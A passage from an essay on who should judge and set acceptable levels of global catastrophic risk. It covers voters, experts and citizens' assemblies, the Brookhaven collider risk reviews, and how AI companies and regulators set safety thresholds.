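Yang and Sandberg (2023) are more optimistic in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. They report a consensus that how a group's members interact matters more than how skilled they are, and that groups do better when everyone speaks for about the same amount of time. But they add that highly correlated members tend to hurt a group's performance, and that global catastrophes are hard to predict because they are unprecedented or there is little data on them.

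Yang and Sandberg also describe how societies discovered some earlier dangers. Clair Patterson built up a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and a few atmospheric scientists documented the loss of ozone. These were small, committed minorities, and we would have learned nothing from a vote among people who had never heard of the problem. Their warnings worked because larger institutions eventually listened. This suggests that researchers should come from many backgrounds and write down their estimates before they confer, so that they keep some independence, but not that we should hold a referendum on how likely extinction is.

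### Do voters restrain their governments?

A public that estimates probabilities badly might still be good at refusing terrible ideas. Cremer and Kemp are surely right that ordinary citizens would be vanishingly unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

But a veto also blocks good ideas. Suppose that 5% of the measures experts recommend would be disastrous and the rest would be useful. If the public rejects 70% of the disastrous ones and 20% of the useful ones, a public vote blocks 3.5 disastrous measures and 19 useful ones for every hundred recommended. The vote is worthwhile if a typical disastrous measure would do more than about five times as much harm as a typical useful one would do good. A vote would probably be worth having on worldwide surveillance, but might not be on a programme to store more grain.

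Cremer and Kemp's first piece of historical evidence is their claim that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition. The best-known version comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elections and a free press give rulers a strong incentive to prevent one. The pattern is strong but has possible exceptions. Malawi had held multiparty elections for eight years when hunger killed at least several hundred people there in 2002.

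The malnutrition exception is more worrying. Famine is sudden, easy to photograph and fairly easy to stop, so voters know whom to blame. Malnutrition kills slowly, so governments can get away with neglecting it. Many global risks are more like malnutrition, since few voters would notice that a government had failed to regulate a laboratory until something escaped from it.

Cremer and Kemp also write that democracies make war less likely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the theory they cite is only that democracies seldom fight one another. The commenter also cited a review by the political scientist Greg Cashman, who found that most studies show no link, or an extremely weak one, between democracy and peacefulness in general. This correction matters because the benefit would then depend on how many countries are democracies. In a world of ten countries, five of them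 democracies, only ten of the 45 pairs that could go to war consist of two democracies. With nine democracies, the number rises to 36. Democracy could therefore prevent many wars once most countries had it, but it would do much less to protect a democracy whose nuclear-armed rival is a dictatorship.

Their claim that women's suffrage makes violent conflict less likely is better evidence for including more people. But if suffrage has this effect because women are on average less willing to support wars, the benefit comes from what the new voters want. It wouldn't follow that adding any group with a different outlook has the same effect.

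Cremer and Kemp cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons. But the only country to have used them in war was a democracy. Voters couldn't have prevented it, because the government kept the bomb secret, but 85% of Americans approved in a Gallup poll in August 1945. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported an experiment in which a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

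These results fit Cremer and Kemp's own explanation that voters refuse risks that could kill them. This self-interest protects voters but does little to protect foreigners. It also does not always restrain governments in an emergency, when frightened voters may demand the repression that Cremer and Kemp fear.

Cremer and Kemp add that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and mention complaints that the public is far too afraid of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They take this as evidence that people care about catastrophe. But people can fear a risk without judging it accurately. If fear of reactors leads a country to burn more coal, for example, its cautious citizens may have chosen the greater danger.

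### People who can't vote yet

The strongest objection is that most of the people human extinction would affect don't exist yet. Imagine a technology that would make everyone alive today richer but create a 1% chance of human extinction after the year 2200. Today's voters would all be dead by then, so self-interest would lead them to approve it. Altruism might stop them, but perhaps not if it cost them much, since the people in Vallinder's survey were much keener on helping future generations than on paying a tax to do it.

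The objection that future people can't vote is strongest for longtermists. If the future could hold 10¹⁴ people, as the Global Priorities Institute estimates, there could be more than 12,000 of them for each person alive now. But the objection doesn't depend on numbers of that size, since it also applies to our great-grandchildren.

Some governments have tried to represent future generations. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on how their decisions affect people not yet born, and Israel and Hungary have had similar officials. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed stronger institutions, including assemblies of citizens chosen by lot to defend the interests of future generations. Others have suggested letting a minority of legislators delay laws that might seriously harm those generations.

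Present voters can ignore such institutions if they have little power, and may abolish them if they have a lot. Israel's parliament didn't replace its first commissioner when his term ended in 2006, and Hungary folded its separate office into that of the general ombudsman a few years after creating it. A constitution could protect a stronger body, but then living people couldn't easily remove representatives who did the job badly, and the future people they represent can't complain.

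The representatives would also have to guess what future people will want. A transhumanist might say that our descendants would never forgive us for banning genetic enhancement, and somebody else might say the same about allowing it. The safest guess is that they will want to exist in reasonable conditions and make their own choices. That gives representatives good grounds to oppose extinction and permanent dictatorship, but little guidance on whether to settle space.

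For the same reason, the objection doesn't show that experts should rule instead. Existential-risk researchers also belong to the present generation, and future people haven't appointed them. They may think about the distant future more often, but a dictator who claimed to act for trillions of unborn people would be harder to contradict than one who claimed to act for his subjects.

### The case for expert rule

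Epistocracy is a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Jason Brennan, one of its best-known defenders, co-wrote a book-length debate with Landemore. Romaniega argues that the theorems Landemore relies on favour a mild epistocracy. The theorems all require some minimum ability, he reasons, so if we don't know how able people are, we have a reason to select for ability. He proposes giving everybody at least one vote and extra weight to those who show better judgement, but says this would need testing.

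Landemore answers that any group of rulers will sooner or later face a problem that only the people it excluded would have understood. Romaniega rightly says she hasn't proved this, but the example of Ada and Ben shows how it could happen. Romaniega's own scheme avoids it in part by excluding nobody.

The best evidence for expertise is that experts and superforecasters beat the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Supporters of expert rule also need evidence that this advantage extends to events that have never happened, which the tournament hasn't provided. And they need experts whose mistakes are reasonably independent and who have no stake in the answer. Experts without a stake are hard to find when the people who know most about a dangerous technology often work for the companies building it.

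Defenders of expert rule also have to explain why it isn't enough for experts to advise. If experts know that a virus is dangerous, they can tell a parliament, which can use their knowledge without handing over its power. Expert rule improves on this only if politicians ignore good advice more often than experts would abuse their authority. Giving specialists some independence seems to have worked in some cases, such as central banking, but a parliament can usually change a central bank's mandate, and mistakes about interest rates are easier to correct than mistakes that lead to extinction.

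Porter and Gibbons (2024) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Existential risk and equal political liberty*. They use the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care a great deal about existential risk, that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises it, and that nobody knows which political systems would. They therefore recommend experimenting with different systems, including some undemocratic ones.

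The admission that nobody knows counts against confident claims on both sides, including Cremer and Kemp's statement that democracies should make fewer mistakes in the long run. But we would learn very slowly from experiments. Suppose one political system carried a 0.1% risk of global catastrophe each year and another carried twice that. If we observed each for a century, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no catastrophe under either, in which case we would learn almost nothing about which was safer. Researchers would have to compare how the systems coped with smaller disasters such as epidemics and industrial accidents, but a government that handles floods well might still fail against a danger nobody has seen before.

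## Who should decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

Even if we knew exactly how likely a catastrophe was, somebody would still have to decide what chance of it is acceptable. Most people would accept a higher chance for a cure for cancer than for a new perfume. Engineers, psychologists and regulators have worked on the problem of acceptable risk since the 1960s, mostly for hazards that kill a few people at a time.

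### How societies set limits

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that accident records show which risks the public has chosen to live with, and that these preferences are stable enough to guide future decisions. He suggested that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

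Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's own data and couldn't reproduce these rules. For voluntary activities, risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit. The curve for involuntary activities had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them arbitrarily. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. The two curves also cross, so there is no fixed ratio between them. Otway and Cohen also showed that the value of electricity, which Starr put at about $1,000 a year per American, comes to about $100 under another approach. Under a cube law, that difference would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000.

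People's behaviour is a poor guide to which risks they consent to. A miner may take a dangerous job because it is the only one in town, and people who started smoking in the 1930s didn't know what cigarettes would do to them. There is also no record of past choices about human extinction to study.

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They rated the risks or benefits of each one, then said whether it was safe enough and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable risk. Someone who rates the risk of driving at 50 and wants it eight times safer would accept a risk of about 6.

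In half of these judgments, participants wanted the activity to be safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, and the share fell to about a quarter. Many of the activities had become safer in the meantime, though the samples also differed. The new participants gave some strange answers that would be hard to turn into regulation. They rated handguns as the riskiest item on the list and on average wanted them hardly any safer, but they wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer.

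The surveys were more consistent about why some risks seem worse than others. In both, people were especially sensitive to dangers they dreaded, which were catastrophic, fatal and hard to control, and to dangers that were new or poorly understood. Engineered pandemics and hostile machines would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that researchers could identify a single threshold of socially acceptable risk.

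Regulators have had to choose numbers anyway. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. American officials more often weigh costs against benefits. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) calls this very probably the most used economic method for judging technologies in the United States, and attributes its failures to the political and ethical biases of the people who use it. Even if this is right, somebody still has to choose the values that go into the calculation.

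### One person's risk and everyone's

A one-in-a-million chance of dying each year is negligible to one person, and adds up to about 1 in 12,500 over 80 years. If all 8 billion people faced that risk separately, about 8,000 would die each year and everyone else would carry on. Suppose instead that a single event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000 a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

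A purely selfish person should be indifferent between these cases, because their own chance of dying is the same in each. The single event is worse only if we care about something besides our own survival, such as our children, our culture or the people who would have lived later. If the future holds 10¹⁴ people, as the Global Priorities Institute estimates, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is 100 million future lives, 12,500 times the expected loss among people alive now.

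Cremer and Kemp expect voters' self-interest to protect humanity from catastrophe. Self-interest does give voters a reason to refuse large risks, but not always small ones. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of dying for a cheap flight has no selfish reason to refuse the same chance of human extinction for a similar reward.

Some regulators treat large accidents as worse than many small ones. For many years, a Dutch guideline for chemical plants and similar sites limited the yearly probability of an accident that killed 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that killed 100 people to 1 in 10 million. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowered the limit a hundredfold. Nobody designed the guideline for extinction, but extending it to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻²³ a year.

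### Gambling with the Earth

Physicists have had to decide what chance of destroying the world is acceptable. An interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, suggests an answer to Rudner's question about the project. The novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959, reported that Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With the population of 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

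*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, casts doubt on this figure. The scientists who studied the danger had found convincing reasons why the atmosphere wouldn't catch fire, but nothing that gave a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. Still, Compton never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that he really did consider about three in a million the acceptable limit. The magazine's readers don't seem to have objected.

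Forty years later, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a collision produced a negatively charged strangelet that lasted long enough, it could attract and absorb nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen.

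The physicists Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek reviewed the danger for Brookhaven. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote a separate assessment at CERN, the European laboratory that was planning similar experiments. Both groups supported the theory with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years. Strangelets would also make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. Each group calculated how high the chance of disaster could be without contradicting this evidence. The table covers the ten years for which Brookhaven planned to run the collider, when the world's population was about six billion.

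| Assessment | Highest chance not ruled out | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven, revised, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven, revised, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| CERN, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, revised, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

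The CERN group called its result "safe and stringent". In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers thought that even their weaker results left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of those results was the 1 in 10,000 figure at the top of the table.

Kent pointed out that no government would let physicists run an experiment that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. He argued that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad, if society shouldn't prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths, and if each extra death is at least as serious as the first. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to account for how many people would die, and the physicists hadn't offered one.

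They had also made elementary mistakes. The CERN group wrote that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the chance of destroying the Earth in that time could be as high as 63%.

Kent suspects that the Brookhaven reviewers were confused about what the Moon's survival shows. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 deadly strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could hardly have survived. Its survival rules out a high probability of disaster. But if the collider had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of deadly strangelets might be just one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size.

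None of this means the collider was dangerous, because the figures are upper limits and the true probability may well have been zero. Kent objected to the claim that the evidence from nature was enough on its own, but he didn't dispute the Brookhaven reviewers' view that the theoretical arguments were. He said we should judge an upper limit by asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high.

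After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what limit on the risk would be acceptable. But he understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version of their review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original. Theoretical physicists and administrators had set the standard for acceptable risk without professional risk managers or representatives of the public. The absence of a disaster since the collider started in 2000 doesn't vindicate the decision, because a gamble with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster nearly always turns out well.

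### How small is small enough?

Kent derived a limit from Britain's existing rules on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until its yearly chance of seriously harming the most exposed people was below one in a million. An accident of this kind would typically kill about five people. An accident that killed everyone would cause the same number of expected deaths if its yearly probability were about 10⁻¹⁵. Also counting the 10¹⁷ people he thought might live on Earth over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²². The CERN group's result was equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times the looser limit.

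Several people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent thought this was a bad argument, because nobody would forgive a company for killing 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more people die naturally.

Others objected that he had ignored the benefits of physics. He admitted that discoveries might save many lives, so weighing the benefits against the risk could justify a higher limit. But the laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that the benefits outweighed it.

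The most serious objection to his limit is that nobody could show that an experiment met it. Ord and colleagues advised allowing for a flaw in the physicists' argument. Even if the chance of a flaw is one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a million, the risk is 10⁻¹², a thousand times the looser limit. Applied literally, the limit would therefore forbid any experiment for which somebody could describe a remotely plausible catastrophe. Kent replied that laboratories could at least do more theoretical work and start with cautious trial experiments. That is reasonable advice, but in giving it he concedes that the limit can't decide the matter by itself.

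Price is more concerned with how people argue about acceptable risk in public than with the exact number. He describes how Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, warned against launching *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986. Their managers agreed at first but gave in after NASA officials objected, and seven astronauts died. Price concludes that decision-makers should expect experts to bring unwelcome news, and should ignore attacks on the experts' motives unless these affect the warning's credibility. He also thinks the burden of proof should fall mainly on people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe. When no institution is responsible for a new danger, he assigns that responsibility to journals, national academies and anyone else with influence over the debate.

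The collider reviewers would have done better to follow this advice, but it doesn't tell anybody when to stop investigating and go ahead. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. With 8 billion people at risk, a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 expected deaths. By his own principle, the limit should be much lower for a disaster that kills everyone than for one that kills a planeload of passengers.

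### Experts or the people at risk

Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi made a well-known case for expert judgement in *Risk Within Reason* (1990). They thought society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and neglects cars and diet. This can lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can spend $100 million either on removing a chemical that would kill two people or on road barriers that would save fifty. If it removes the chemical because voters fear it, 48 more people die.

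Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) discussed their charge in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* and noted that most people who die prematurely don't die in collective disasters. But past deaths are no guide to the risk of human extinction, since it can't have caused any yet. The collider case also weakens the argument, because experts were the ones who mishandled small probabilities there, and they erred towards taking the risk.

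People who give more weight to involuntary or catastrophic risks may know that cars kill more people than nuclear power and still object more strongly to a danger that someone else has imposed on them. *Science, Values, & Risk* reports that many experts have treated such attitudes as emotional or irrational, and that campaigns since the mid-1980s to communicate risk better haven't ended the conflict. If the disagreement is partly about values, we shouldn't expect better explanations to end it.

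Supporters of public control can accept that experts would make better decisions. A surgeon usually knows better than her patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but she still needs the patient's consent. Cremer and Kemp similarly want ordinary citizens to approve policies on catastrophic risk because citizens will bear it. On this view, if nobody had authorised the Brookhaven physicists to set the limit, they would have wronged everyone by taking even a small chance with our lives, however careful their calculations.

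The comparison with surgery is limited because a patient who refuses an operation affects mainly himself, whereas nobody can opt out of the end of the world. If everyone had to consent, any one of 8 billion people could veto any experiment. If a majority were enough, it would impose the risk on the minority who objected. Refusing can also be dangerous, since a ban on risky research might prevent the development of a vaccine. If American voters approved a collider, they would be consenting on behalf of only about 4% of the people it could kill.

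Defenders of expert control can also argue that citizens consent indirectly, by electing the governments that appoint regulators. Few people feel wronged by never having voted on aircraft safety standards. This is a strong reply where a legislature has given a regulator the job and can take it back. The physicists at Brookhaven couldn't have relied on it, since nobody had asked the public or its representatives what chance of destroying the Earth they would tolerate.

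The obvious compromise is for experts to estimate the risk and citizens to set the limit. Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others is similar. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anybody proposed a particular experiment, with experts who had no stake in it taking part. Agreeing in advance would make it harder for a laboratory to adjust the standard to suit its plans.

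The collider illustrates a problem with this division of labour. Suppose citizens had set a limit of 1 in a billion. The Brookhaven reviewers' revised results run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on their assumptions about strangelets, so the physicists' choice of assumptions would have determined whether the collider passed. Citizens would have had to decide how cautious the assumptions should be as well as what limit to set, and they couldn't have done that without learning some of the physics.

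Experts would also have trouble interpreting what citizens asked for. The public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on whether people answer in odds or percentages, and their answers about acceptable risk might well do the same. A limit on each project also wouldn't control the total risk. If a thousand projects each carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction every year, the combined risk would be about 0.1% a year, which no citizen had approved. Some authority would have to divide the permitted risk among laboratories, companies and countries.

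So the compromise works best when experts broadly agree on the estimate and citizens have time to discuss the limit, as they can in a citizens' assembly. For dangers without precedent, citizens also need some say over the assumptions.

### Who sets the limits for AI?

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods that these companies could borrow from aviation, finance, nuclear power and biological laboratories. One is the risk matrix, a grid that rates an event by its likelihood and severity to help a company decide whether it must act. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before they release a system. That agreement does not settle who should decide which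 results are acceptable.

The companies usually base their thresholds on what a system can do, not on how likely it is to cause a disaster. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules defined a capability as "critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, such as the deaths of thousands of people. On 1 September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, AFP reported, it began to release the model to selected customers. OpenAI had written the threshold, tested the model and judged which precautions were sufficient.

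A company can also change its own limit. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But companies do sometimes enforce their limits. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model after it failed internal safety tests.

European law gives officials more power over the process. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It asks developers of the most advanced models to define in advance what level of risk they would accept, justify it, and not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The European Commission can examine their reasoning, but the company still proposes the limit.

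In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It would be useful for an auditor to discover that a company had broken its own rules. But auditors don't usually decide how much risk the public should bear, and the reported terms don't set a maximum level of risk.

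The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass humans, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists and the public would each have a veto. This resembles the compromise between experts and citizens, except that the statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure public support, or in which countries.

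That month the institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so we should be a little wary of its wording, but the gap is wide. The poll doesn't show what probability of disaster the public would accept, because people may mean different things by "safe". The 30% threshold in Coleman and colleagues' survey doesn't show this either, because that survey was about priorities, and people can refuse to let a company take a 1% risk with their lives and still want the government to put healthcare first.

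The exact limit may matter less for AI than it did for the collider, because the risk estimates are so much higher. Even the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people and is 38,000 times the upper limit that Price suggested. That estimate covers the whole technology over most of a century, so no single company is responsible for all of the risk. Still, AI would fail nearly any standard that regulators apply to factories or aircraft.

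Those who want to continue can answer that the benefits are also much larger. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 30 million lives in five years, and people who counted only the living might reasonably accept the gamble. Longtermists who count 10¹⁴ future people should refuse it, unless AI would also reduce other risks of extinction. A public that discounted the distant future might therefore accept more risk than the philosophers whom Cremer and Kemp criticise. If only American and European voters had a say, they would also be deciding for the nine in ten people who live elsewhere.

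## How can citizens take part in studying and ranking catastrophic risks?

Cremer and Kemp want the field's policy recommendations to go through citizens' assemblies, but they don't explain how these would work. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, meaning a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments and campaigners have organised hundreds of mini-publics, mostly on local matters such as planning and transport, though a few have dealt with climate change or AI.

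### How an assembly works

Whoever sets the question for a citizens' assembly can influence the result more than any member. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members could choose the measures but not the target. Similarly, a government that asked an assembly how to make research on dangerous viruses safer, rather than whether scientists should do it at all, would be assuming that the research will continue.

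The organisers then invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population by age, sex, education and so on. Most people decline, so the volunteers may be unusual in ways this matching doesn't correct. If one person in five worries a lot about human extinction, and they are three times as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up 43% of the volunteers. Balancing the group by age and sex would hardly change that, so the organisers would have to ask about people's worries before the draw. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes an assembly that took account of its members' attitudes to climate change in this way.

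Next, experts brief the members and answer their questions. Whoever picks the experts can mislead the members even if every expert is honest. An assembly that heard only from Ord would start with a much higher estimate of the risk from AI than one that heard only from a typical superforecaster. The safest arrangement is to have a committee of people who disagree choose the experts, and to let members request other experts.

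Members then talk in small groups, with facilitators who make sure everybody speaks. Discussion can improve a group's judgement when people share what they know, or worsen it when they copy each other. Yang and Sandberg describe an experiment in which a committed minority of around 25% could change the convention that a whole group followed. At a table of eight, that would be two people. Moral opinions are probably harder to change than conventions, but organisers can still limit a minority's influence by reshuffling the groups between sessions.

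Finally, the members write recommendations and vote on them, and the authority that asked the question responds. Staff who merge hundreds of draft sentences into a few proposals can change their meaning, so members need to approve the final wording. The authority can also distort the result by accepting the recommendations it already liked and ignoring the others. This is harder if it has promised to answer every recommendation publicly by a set date.

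### What other methods can do

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and other methods do some of the same work better.

| Method | What participants do | What it can deliver | What it can't deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Answer alone, with little or no preparation | A large population's values and rough priorities | Considered judgements |
| Deliberative poll | Answer, learn and discuss, then answer again | Evidence of how informed discussion changes people's views | Proposals that participants wrote together |
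| Online tools such as Polis | Vote on short statements and add their own | Widely shared concerns, cheaply and at scale | Probabilities, or decisions about difficult trade-offs |
| Structured expert elicitation | Estimate, discuss, then estimate again | Probabilities, with a range of uncertainty | Public values or consent |
| Citizens' assembly | Learn, discuss, write proposals and vote | Considered values, rankings and some legitimacy | Reliable probabilities |

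In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants answer privately and don't have to agree on anything, so they are under less pressure to conform than members of an assembly. Organisers can also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, to see whether opinions would have changed anyway. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, and the organisers compared their answers with those of control groups, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

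Polis asks people to agree or disagree with short statements written by other participants. It groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that every group supports. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used Polis to collect principles for AI from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a language model to follow them. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed ordinary tasks equally well. This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change a technology. But people can support a principle such as "AI should be safe" without deciding how much they would give up for it.

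Neither method is good for estimating the probability of a nuclear war. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is better suited to that. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, discuss why they differ and privately estimate again. The organisers average the second estimates.

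The discussion is useful partly because experts often interpret the same question differently. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of a severe pandemic at 1%, 2% and 30%, which averages 11%. When they talk, they may find that the third was counting every new strain of flu. If that expert revises the estimate to 3%, the average falls to 2%.

Experts can also rank dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Comparing such a ranking with one made by citizens would show where experts and citizens disagree, but not whether the cause is a difference in knowledge or in values.

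### Ranking the risks of AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) comes closest to a public ranking of AI's dangers. In June 2023 the non-profit recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Over two weeks, participants used the website AllOurIdeas to choose between pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and they could add statements of their own.

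The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, but all five of the most popular came from participants. The top one was a warning against relying too much on a technology that people don't understand. This supports letting the public write the options, since a survey of only the organisers' statements would have missed all five. However, the fourth most popular statement was that AI should help people and not hurt them. Broad statements like that do well in paired comparisons because few people disagree with them, but they don't help a company decide what to do.

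The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance, which concern how society handles risks, had the highest average scores. Among the dangers themselves, misuse scored highest, followed by unreliable performance. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over, came third among the dangers and sixth overall. So these Americans took the field's main worry about AI seriously, but ranked it below more familiar problems.

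The organisers also deleted some statements, including one that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they couldn't act on it. That is reasonable in an exercise meant to find risks that AI companies could test for. But it means we can't learn from the ranking how many participants would have preferred to stop the technology, the option that Cremer and Kemp accuse researchers of neglecting.

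OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Six participants, recruited from the first few volunteers, met the company to discuss them. OpenAI agreed that it needed to evaluate overreliance more thoroughly, and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. Most of its reply described work it was already doing, so it's hard to tell whether the exercise changed anything.

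### What governments do with the advice

The French convention had far more political support. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, at a cost of about €5 million, or over €30,000 per member. They agreed on 149 proposals, which Macron had promised would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation.

He rejected three proposals almost immediately, including a tax on dividends, and parliament weakened others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, for instance, but the law set the limit at two and a half. When they met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. Several of the proposals did become law, as Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda*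 (2026) points out.

We shouldn't count every change to the French citizens' convention's proposals as a failure, because an elected parliament has a better claim to make laws than 150 people chosen by lot. Macron's mistake was to promise more than he could deliver. In 2020, the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK reported to six committees of the House of Commons, but ministers hadn't asked for their advice or promised to follow it.

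The European Commission made a less ambitious promise to a more recent citizens' panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months to discuss AI, crisis preparedness and other subjects. They gave the Commission 23 recommendations, which it said would inform its work on democratic resilience. That promise is easy to keep, because officials can reject a recommendation and still say it informed their work.

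Existential-risk researchers who want citizens to approve their proposals would face a worse version of this problem, because no single authority is responsible for most of the dangers they study. For example, a government can adopt an assembly's advice about its own laboratories, but it can't carry out advice about another country's missiles.

### The world in a room of a hundred

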